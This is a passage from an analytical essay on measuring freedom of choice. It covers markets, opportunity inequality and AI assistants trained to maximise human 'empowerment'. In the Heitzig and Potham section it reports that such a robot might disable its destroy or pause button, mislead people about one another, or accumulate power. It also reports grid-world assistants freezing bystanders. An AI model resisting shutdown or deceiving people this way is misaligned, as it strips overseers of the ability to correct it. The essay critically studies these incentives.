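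In the other direction, each ranking A ≻ B requires the weights in A to add up to more than those in B. A finite list of such inequalities has a solution unless some of them, perhaps with repetitions, add up to a contradiction. They do so only if the menus on the two sides contain the same options overall. But then a group holding the lower-ranked menus could exchange options until each member held a higher-ranked one, which the condition rules out. (To get ties right as well, the condition must also rule out reallocations that make somebody freer and nobody less free.)

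The condition is a stronger assumption than it looks. Suppose Ann has two cars, one red and one blue, and Ben can use the train or the tram. If Ann exchanges the blue car for Ben's tram pass, each of them can travel both by road and by rail. Each menu's score on the attribute measure from the discussion of diversity rises from 7 to 12. So if diversity adds to freedom, a reallocation can make everyone freer, much as trade can make everyone better off. The condition suits goods whose contribution to freedom does not depend on what else a person has, which is the assumption behind strong independence.

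### Whether markets make people as free as possible

If exchange can increase everyone's freedom, does a competitive market leave any of those gains unused? Sen took up this question in *Markets and Freedoms* (1993), which reassesses markets by their effect on individual freedom instead of welfare.

His result, as Tadenuma and Xu restate it, assumes that one menu offers more freedom than another only if it contains something the person prefers to everything on the other. He did not claim that a better option is always enough for more freedom. With this assumption, the efficiency of markets in freedom follows from their ordinary efficiency:

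1. Suppose other menus would give somebody more freedom than the market does and nobody less, and that everyone could take their favourite from these menus at the same time.
2. Everyone's favourite would then be at least as good as what they get in the market, and somebody's would be better.
3. But under the standard conditions, a competitive market leaves no way to make somebody better off without making somebody else worse off.

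The result requires that everyone can take their favourite at once. Suppose Ann and Ben each value a combination by multiplying the tickets by the litres. In the market, each takes 20 tickets and 20 litres, worth 400. Now suppose each can instead choose any combination with at most 40 litres in which twice the tickets plus the litres is at most 60. The best choice is 15 tickets and 30 litres, worth 450, which is better than anything the market offers them. Either could have it if the other left enough tickets and litres, but they cannot both have it, because that would take 60 litres and there are only 40. Tadenuma and Xu use an example of this kind to show that markets can fail a stricter test of efficiency in freedom.

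Comparing menus by inclusion alone also favours the market. If Ann's menu includes her budget set and a combination worth more than 40, taking that combination leaves Ben with goods worth less than 40. If Ben's menu still includes his own budget set, he can choose more of some good without giving up any of the others, so he has no reason to accept that. The two menus are therefore not feasible together, and the market passes the test. This result is weak, because inclusion leaves most pairs of menus unranked.

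The market can leave people less free than they could be if they count every larger menu as freer and also rank menus when neither contains the other. Tadenuma and Xu suppose that people add up the utility of all the bundles on a menu, much as Fayard and colleagues weight each point by its value. In Tadenuma and Xu's example, two people's market menus each lose some bundles with almost none of the first good and gain some with almost none of the second. Each person still chooses the same bundle, but values the bundles gained more than the ones lost, so both are freer by their own standard.

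The result therefore depends mainly on Sen's assumption. Tadenuma and Xu point out that a complete ranking of menus that satisfies this assumption must be the indirect-utility rule. For people with such rankings, the claim that markets promote freedom efficiently adds little to the familiar claim that they satisfy preferences efficiently.

### Unequal menus

An efficient distribution of freedom can be very unequal. Basteck and Lojkine observe that even a dictatorship maximises freedom in their sense, because any change that gives others more options leaves the dictator with fewer.

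Measures of inequality between menus have mostly relied on counting options. Kranich's rule in *Equitable opportunities* compares two people by the difference in how many options they have. In *The Measurement of Opportunity Inequality* (1995), Ok and Kranich adapt the idea of an income transfer from rich to poor that does not reverse their positions. In their version, the person with fewer options gains one of the other person's options, and the other person keeps it too. If both have the same number, each gains one of the other's options.

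Suppose Ann has only the train, and Ben has the red car and the blue car. A first step also gives Ann the red car, so each has two options. A second step gives Ann the blue car and Ben the train, so both have all three. Ok and Kranich call one distribution more equal than another if such steps lead from the second distribution to the first. They prove that this is true exactly when every social welfare function that is averse to inequality, in their sense, ranks the first distribution higher.

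Under Kranich's rule, however, the second step cannot increase equality, because Ann and Ben already have two options each. The rule also implies that taking away one of Ben's cars at the start would have made the distribution perfectly equal. Ok and Kranich's ordering does not favour this, because none of its steps removes an option from anyone.

Bringing in preferences causes a different problem. Suppose Ann and Ben both prefer the train to the red car and the red car to the blue one, and rank menus first by number and then by their best option. Ann has only the train and Ben has both cars, so Ben starts out ahead. Giving Ann either car would put her ahead, because they would each have two options and hers would include the train. This reverses their positions, so it does not count as an equalising step. Equalising steps can therefore never give them both all three options. Ok and Kranich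 find this "very troubling". They use counting because it is simple, and say that its main defect is that it ignores people's preferences.

Their measures have the same defect. Under Kranich's rule, a person who can only take the train and a person who can only hop have equal opportunities, unless someone counts the train's two departures as separate options. *Equitable opportunities in economic environments* (Kranich 1996) extends the approach to continuous menus such as budget sets, where counting no longer works, by replacing the number of options with a numerical measure of each person's advantage.

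Ok and Kranich's equalising steps also assume that Ben can share an option without losing it. This is true of the right to vote or to enter a profession. But if there is just one red car, Ann can have it only on days when Ben does not.

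## AI systems built to preserve people's options

Some AI researchers want to build assistants around measures like counting because these measures ignore people's preferences, a feature Ok and Kranich saw as a defect. An assistant usually learns what people want from their instructions, behaviour or ratings, and then tries to bring it about. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) point out in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* that people's values may be hard to express as a score and may change over time, and that a system trained to maximise such a score may learn to manipulate people. The alternative is an assistant that protects and enlarges what a person can do, whatever they turn out to want.

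The essay *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* puts the case boldly:

1. Almost any long-term goal is easier to reach with more knowledge, health, wealth and influence.
2. So an AI system that gives people more control over their future helps them whatever their goals are.
3. The values that go beyond this are the ones most likely to change, so a system that learned them wrongly, or fixed them in place, could do lasting harm.
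4. So a safe system does not need a detailed model of human values.

This is close to Carter's comparison of freedom with money. It supports giving people options as a means to whatever they want, but gives no reason to provide options that nobody could want. The essay adds that a system seeking power for itself and one seeking it for people would need nearly the same technology, and treats this as good news. The similarity also means that a small mistake about whose power to increase could be disastrous.

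### Empowerment

Most of these proposals start from empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv defined in 2005. They wanted a drive that would help an animal or robot survive without a specific goal. They argued that a bacterium moving towards sugar and a person earning money both gain options, so the drive could be to increase one's options.

Empowerment measures how much an agent's next n actions can influence the situation they lead to:

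empowerment = max I(A; S), where I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A).

Here A is the sequence of actions and S the resulting state of the world. H(S) is the entropy of S, meaning how uncertain an observer is about S, in bits. H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains once the observer knows the actions. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could randomise between action sequences. (Klyubin and colleagues originally used what the agent senses afterwards, but then an agent could raise its score by standing in front of a mirror. Many later researchers use states.)

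If every action has a certain result, empowerment depends only on the number of states the agent can reach:

1. Knowing the actions removes all uncertainty about the result, so H(S | A) = 0 and I(A; S) = H(S).
2. The entropy of k possible states is at most log₂ k, which it reaches when all k are equally likely.
3. The agent can make them equally likely by picking one action sequence for each reachable state and choosing among these at random.
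4. So empowerment is log₂ k.

The logarithm preserves order, so empowerment ranks situations in the same order as the cardinality rule. M1 and M2 each have one bit of empowerment, and M3 and M4 have none.

As a small example, a person stands on a five-by-five board and has two moves. In each move they can stay put or step up, down, left or right.

| Starting square | Squares within reach | Empowerment in bits |
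|---|---|---|
| Centre | 13 | 3.70 |
| Middle of a side | 9 | 3.17 |
| Corner | 6 | 2.58 |
| Corner, with a box on one neighbouring square | 4 | 2 |
| Corner, with boxes on both neighbouring squares | 1 | 0 |

An assistant designed to increase this person's empowerment should clear the boxes away from a blocked corner, even if it doesn't know where the person wants to go. Removing the first box increases empowerment by 2 bits, and removing the second adds 0.58 bits.

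When results are uncertain, empowerment can differ from the ability to get what one wants. In the example of the commuter and the signaller, the car park leads to the red car, and the station leads to the train or, if there is a strike, to hopping. If a strike is as likely as not, the outcome still always shows which way the commuter went. The commuter's empowerment is therefore one bit, the same as with a free choice between the train and the red car, even though a commuter who wants the train gets it only half the time.

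The definition also assumes that people can find any sequence of actions they are able to perform. *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* points out that anyone can type the string of characters that would give them control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency. The measure counts this wealth as within their reach, although they have no way of finding the string.

### The first assistants

Computing empowerment exactly is impractical when there are many states or many steps to look ahead, so researchers have trained assistants on approximations. In 2020, Du and colleagues had an assistant simulate random behaviour by the person and measure how widely the end states varied. In 2022, Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques used the number of states the person could reach.

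In one of Franzmeyer and colleagues' grid worlds, the assistant learned to open a door for the other agent without knowing that agent's goal. When a reward lay at the end of a tunnel, an assistant that looked far enough ahead moved aside to let the other agent in, but one with a shorter horizon blocked the way, because an agent entering a tunnel has few places to go at first. In a game of tag, assistants trained to preserve an agent's choices protected it better than assistants trained directly on the game's objective.

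Myers and colleagues (2024) dropped the maximum from the definition and used the person's actual behavior, calling the result effective empowerment. It is easier to estimate in large worlds, but it measures freedom differently. If a commuter with M1 is equally likely to take the train and the red car, effective empowerment is one bit. If they take the train nine times out of ten, it is 0.47 bits, and if they always take it, it is zero, the same as if the car did not exist. Like Arrow's measure, it assigns no value to options that a person is certain not to use.

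### A coding assistant that stops at decisions

According to Ellis and colleagues, the earlier assistants mostly worked in simple grid worlds or video games, and they are the first to use the idea to train language-model agents. Their assistant suggests the next piece of code, which the programmer can accept or reject. Such assistants often write too much, so the programmer accepts a long suggestion and then has to fix the part based on a wrong guess.

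The training method uses programs that already exist, with no ratings from people:

1. Cut a program off at a random point.
2. Have a language model estimate the probability of the text that actually follows, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.
3. Multiply these probabilities together until the product falls below a threshold.
4. Train the assistant to write the text up to that point and then stop.

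Suppose the threshold is 0.8 and the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.98, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.6. Their cumulative products are 0.98, 0.93, 0.84 and 0.50, so the assistant learns to write three tokens and leave the fourth to the programmer.

Predictable text has low effective empowerment because a programmer's next token cannot give an observer more information about the rest of the program than the observer's uncertainty about that token. The assistant therefore writes the predictable text so that the programmer can get to the decisions sooner. But unpredictable text may also matter little. Whether a programmer calls a variable "total" or "sum" is hard to predict and affects much of the later text. As in the blue car example, the measure counts this as a choice, although the program does the same thing either way.

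Ellis and colleagues first tested the assistant on 554 competitive programming problems, with another language model, Gemma-3-27B-it, simulating the programmer. On average, the simulated programmer's success rate was 192% higher than with an assistant trained to write a fixed number of tokens. Gemma had also written the programs used in training, so the assistant may have learned patterns specific to Gemma's code. But the success rate was also higher than with the other assistants when Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct simulated the programmer.

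They then ran a double-blind study with 18 people. Each worked on one of two problems, first alone for 25 minutes and then with two assistants in random order, for 15 minutes each. The comparison assistant was the same language model without the training, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion.

| | Trained to empower | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| People who would rather use it | 14 | 4 |
| People who found its suggestions more relevant | 11 | 7 |
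| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Share of suggestions accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

If people had no preference, at least 14 of the 18 would choose the new assistant only about 1.5% of the time. The difference in relevance could easily be chance. People evidently liked an assistant that interrupted less and guessed less, but the study doesn't show that they valued having more options. Comparing it with an assistant that stopped equally often at arbitrary points would have been a better test of whether they did.

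Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, use effective empowerment to measure how capable the AI agents themselves are. In tests on web tasks, it was closely correlated with success. The theoretical link between empowerment and success depends on the assumption that rewards are spread evenly over all states, in which case empowerment gives a lower bound on the average reward. Foster's defence of counting needed a similar assumption about preferences.

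### The person standing nearby

All these assistants help one person, which may leave other people worse off. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, placed a user, a bystander and an assistant on five-by-five grids with walls and boxes. The assistant learned to help the user either by maximising the user's effective empowerment or by inferring the user's goal and helping to reach it. Neither method took account of the bystander.

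Yang and colleagues say that an assistant disempowers the bystander if the bystander's effective empowerment, summed over time, is lower than it would be with an assistant that acts at random. They generated 100 boards for each of four kinds of assistant. The table shows the share of boards on which the bystander was disempowered.

| What the assistant can do | Maximising the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
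|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box at any time | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box, and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

An assistant that could only push boxes harmed the bystander by standing on the bystander's goal for the rest of the episode. One that could freeze the bystander did so whenever the bystander moved near the user. Yang and colleagues think the assistant that inferred goals treated the bystander's movements as noise to suppress, whereas the one that maximised empowerment expected the bystander to move at random and had less reason to interfere.

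The random assistant is an awkward standard for judging disempowerment. On some boards the bystander started trapped in a corner, and the trained assistant left the box where it was. This counted as disempowerment because a random assistant would sometimes have moved the box, although the bystander was no worse off than with no assistant. A random assistant that can freeze people presumably sometimes does, which lowers the standard and may explain part of the fall to 27%. The percentages also measure only how often the bystander lost something, so a tiny loss counts the same as a large one.

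### Counting the goals a person can reach

In 2025, Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham proposed replacing empowerment with a measure of the ability to attain goals, and in August 2026 they derived a revised version from axioms. In both versions, a goal is a set of states in which the person would have what they want. The AI system, which they call a robot, considers many possible goals without forming any belief about which one the person has.

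In the revised version, Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, define a person's power as

I = log₂ (the sum of C(g)² over all possible goals g),

where C(g) is the probability that the person would attain g if they had that goal, discounted for delay. The exponent can be any number above 1, but they argue that 2 is a natural choice. Two of their axioms resemble those that lead to the cardinality rule. Neutrality means that only the probabilities matter, and not which goals they belong to. Independence means that a goal the person can attain equally well in two situations does not affect how these compare. If someone can attain any of k goals for certain, their power is log₂ k, which is empowerment again.

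The two measures differ when people can fail. Suppose the goals are the separate ways of getting home. In the strike, the commuter can get home by red car for certain, and by train or by hopping half the time each. The squares of these probabilities sum to 1 + ¼ + ¼ = 1.5, so the commuter's power is 0.58 bits, compared with one bit of empowerment. Squaring the probabilities makes reliable options count for more.

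People also make mistakes, and more options give them more chances to do so. Suppose a person is nine times as likely to pick the option they want as any one of the others. With k options, they get what they want with probability 9/(8 + k).

| Options | Chance of getting the one they want | Power in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0 |
| 2 | 90% | 0.70 |
| 4 | 75% | 1.17 |
| 8 | 56% | 1.34 |
| 16 | 38% | 1.17 |
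| 24 | 28% | 0.92 |

The robot would offer about eight options, whereas a robot that maximised empowerment would offer as many as possible. This limit depends both on the person's mistakes and on how strongly the designers prefer reliability, because power would keep rising with the number of options if the probabilities were not squared.

The robot also has a reason to ask for confirmation because people make mistakes. Suppose a person gives the wrong order or the wrong answer 10% of the time, and each step is discounted by 1% for delay. If the robot obeys at once, the person's discounted chance of getting what they want is 89%. With one confirmation it is 96.4%, and with two it is 95.8%, so the robot asks once.

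The robot also gains by being predictable. If it has two unlabelled buttons, a person who wants one particular result gets it half the time, and their power is log₂ (¼ + ¼) = −1 bit. Labelling the buttons raises their power to +1 bit. In the 2025 version, people expect the worst behaviour that the robot has not ruled out, which gives it another reason to commit to limits on its behaviour.

### Sharing power between people and over time

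If there are several people, the robot has to combine their power into one number. Heitzig and Potham use

P = −log₂ (the sum of 2^(−ξI) over all people),

where a larger ξ gives more protection to those with the least power. They derive this form from axioms such as the principle that transferring power from a stronger person to a weaker one is an improvement, the idea that Ok and Kranich adapted to menus.

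Suppose that ξ is 1 and that Ann and Ben have one bit each, so the sum is ½ + ½ = 1. If the robot takes away Ann's last choice, her term alone rises to 1, and the sum exceeds 1 however much power Ben gains, so the robot refuses. If Cara also has one bit, the sum starts at 1.5. When Ann loses her choice and the other two go from one bit to three, the sum falls to 1 + ⅛ + ⅛ = 1.25, and the robot accepts. Protecting one person's last choice against gains to k others requires ξ to be at least log₂ (k + 1), which is about 20 for a million others. In 2025, Heitzig and Potham chose ξ = 1 to protect each person's last choice, but in a large population this guarantee is much weaker than it sounds.

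The robot handles time in a similar way. For each moment it computes 2^(−ηP), adds up these terms with later ones discounted, and tries to keep the total low. If η is 1, two moments at one bit each give ½ + ½ = 1 before discounting, while a moment at zero followed by one at two bits gives 1 + ¼. So the robot avoids leaving people powerless for a while in order to give them more power later. Another parameter makes it averse to uncertainty about the future. The robot favours actions with higher scores but doesn't always take the best one, in case the measure has missed something important.

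*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) contains the only simulation of this approach. A robot shared a small grid world with a simulated person stuck behind a locked door, and every open square was a possible goal. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way, so the objective can produce helpful behaviour without a guess at the person's goal. The simulation included only one person, so it did not test the rule for sharing power. The 2026 paper works out the robot's behaviour mathematically in simple situations and leaves experiments to a companion paper.

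Heitzig and Potham report several incentives that people may not want:

- The robot will usually let people pause it, but will probably disable a button that destroys it, because people would permanently lose its help. If it considers its help important enough, it may disable the pause button too.
- It may give people false beliefs about one another when that makes them coordinate better.
- It may gain more power than it gives people, for instance if it does research whose results only it can understand.
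- It will withhold the means of self-harm from people it thinks likely to use them, because harm would reduce their later power.

Heitzig and Potham write that these effects occur only when they increase people's power by the measure, and that it is therefore unclear whether they are undesirable. This is a weak defence, since the worry is that the measure is wrong. A robot that overestimates how much it helps people would refuse to let them switch it off, leaving them unable to correct the mistake. Heitzig and Potham call for independent attempts to find faults in the approach.

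### For and against counting a person's options

The strongest argument for these systems is that they do not have to guess what anyone wants. Heitzig and Potham argue that an observer cannot reliably infer goals from behaviour, and that goals change anyway. If a person changes their mind, a system that has kept their options open does less damage than one committed to its first guess. It can also be less paternalistic, as with the coding assistant that leaves the decisions to the programmer. But the robot that withholds dangerous things is still somewhat paternalistic. It withholds them to protect a person's later options instead of their welfare, which may make little difference to the person refused.

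Sen's objection to counting options applies fully to empowerment. A person who can only take the train has the same empowerment as one who can only hop. For someone who can already take the train, permission to hop adds one bit, and so does a car. Deciding which options are worth having requires a value judgement, and the designers make one when they choose what the system's model of the world records. If it records only people's locations, a ban on speaking does not lower their empowerment.

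Heitzig and Potham answer that the list of possible goals can come from statistics about what people generally want, with no data on the individual. They also suggest weighting the goals by how likely each is and updating the weights over time, which would place the robot somewhere between their approach and one that infers preferences. Either step would let the train count for more than hopping, but would also bring back the problems of a reference set of preferences, because the options of someone with unusual tastes would count for little. The robot would still have to guess what people want, though for people in general rather than for the individual.

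Empowerment is open to the diversity objection because it ranks M1 and M2 equally, even though the options in M2 are near-duplicates. A more detailed model of the world makes this worse by splitting one state into many. Heitzig and Potham acknowledged in 2025 that goals consisting of single states would behave badly as the model becomes more detailed, which is one reason they define goals as sets of states. If the goals are to travel by rail, by car and on foot, M1 is worth one bit and M2 none.

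Goals in the 2026 version may also overlap. Suppose the list includes each of the four ways home as well as the three modes of travel. M1 then allows four goals (the train, rail, the red car and any car), M2 allows three, and M3 and M4 allow two each, so M1 ≻ M2 ≻ M3 ~ M4. This is Nehring and Puppe's method of adding up attributes, with equal weights. It handles the blue car well, but someone still has to decide which goals to list.

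Commitments reduce a person's options, which creates a problem for option-preserving assistants that has no exact counterpart in the arguments of Sen or the diversity theorists. A commuter who takes the train home no longer has a choice of how to travel. An assistant that aimed only to preserve that choice would have a reason to keep the commuter outside the office all evening, much as the short-sighted assistant kept the other agent out of the tunnel. Looking further ahead solved the problem there because more options lay beyond the tunnel, but some commitments, such as having a child, permanently close off options.

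Heitzig and Potham's robot eventually obeys, because a person whose orders it never carries out cannot attain any goal. But obeying an irreversible order also ends the person's power to change it, so the more patient the robot is, the more often it asks for confirmation. It would also serve Gul and Pesendorfer's diner poorly, since she wants the burger off the menu. If the salad and the burger are both possible goals, and she attains whichever goal she has with probability p when both are on the menu, the two together are worth log₂(2p²) bits and the salad alone is worth zero. The robot would remove the burger only if p were below about 71%, however unpleasant she found it to resist. A simple alternative is to let people's explicit requests override the measure, but then the system needs another rule for requests made by mistake.

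The experiments of Yang and colleagues show the scarcity problem in practice, since a square that one person occupies is closed to another. The user can still gain without the bystander losing, which scarcity rules out when freedom is a sum of fixed weights. When the empowerment-maximising assistant could move any box, not just those beside it, the share of boards on which the bystander lost fell from 56% to 31%. Yang and colleagues suggest that the assistant got in the bystander's way less because it had more ways to help the user.

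They also tried an assistant that maximised the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. On 106 of 110 generated boards, an assistant working for the user alone disempowered the bystander, a much larger share than in the main experiment, so these boards were probably not typical. The joint assistant increased the bystander's empowerment on 52% of those 106 boards and made no significant difference on the rest, but the user reached significantly fewer goals.

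A plain sum also permits changes that Heitzig and Potham's rule forbids when ξ = 1. For example, if the user and the bystander have one bit each, a change leaving the user with three bits and the bystander with none raises the sum from two to three. Choosing between the two rules means deciding how much of the user's freedom the assistant should give up for a stranger's, and Yang and colleagues concede that there is no correct answer to check the weights against. An assistant that served its owner and every passer-by equally would also be hard to sell.
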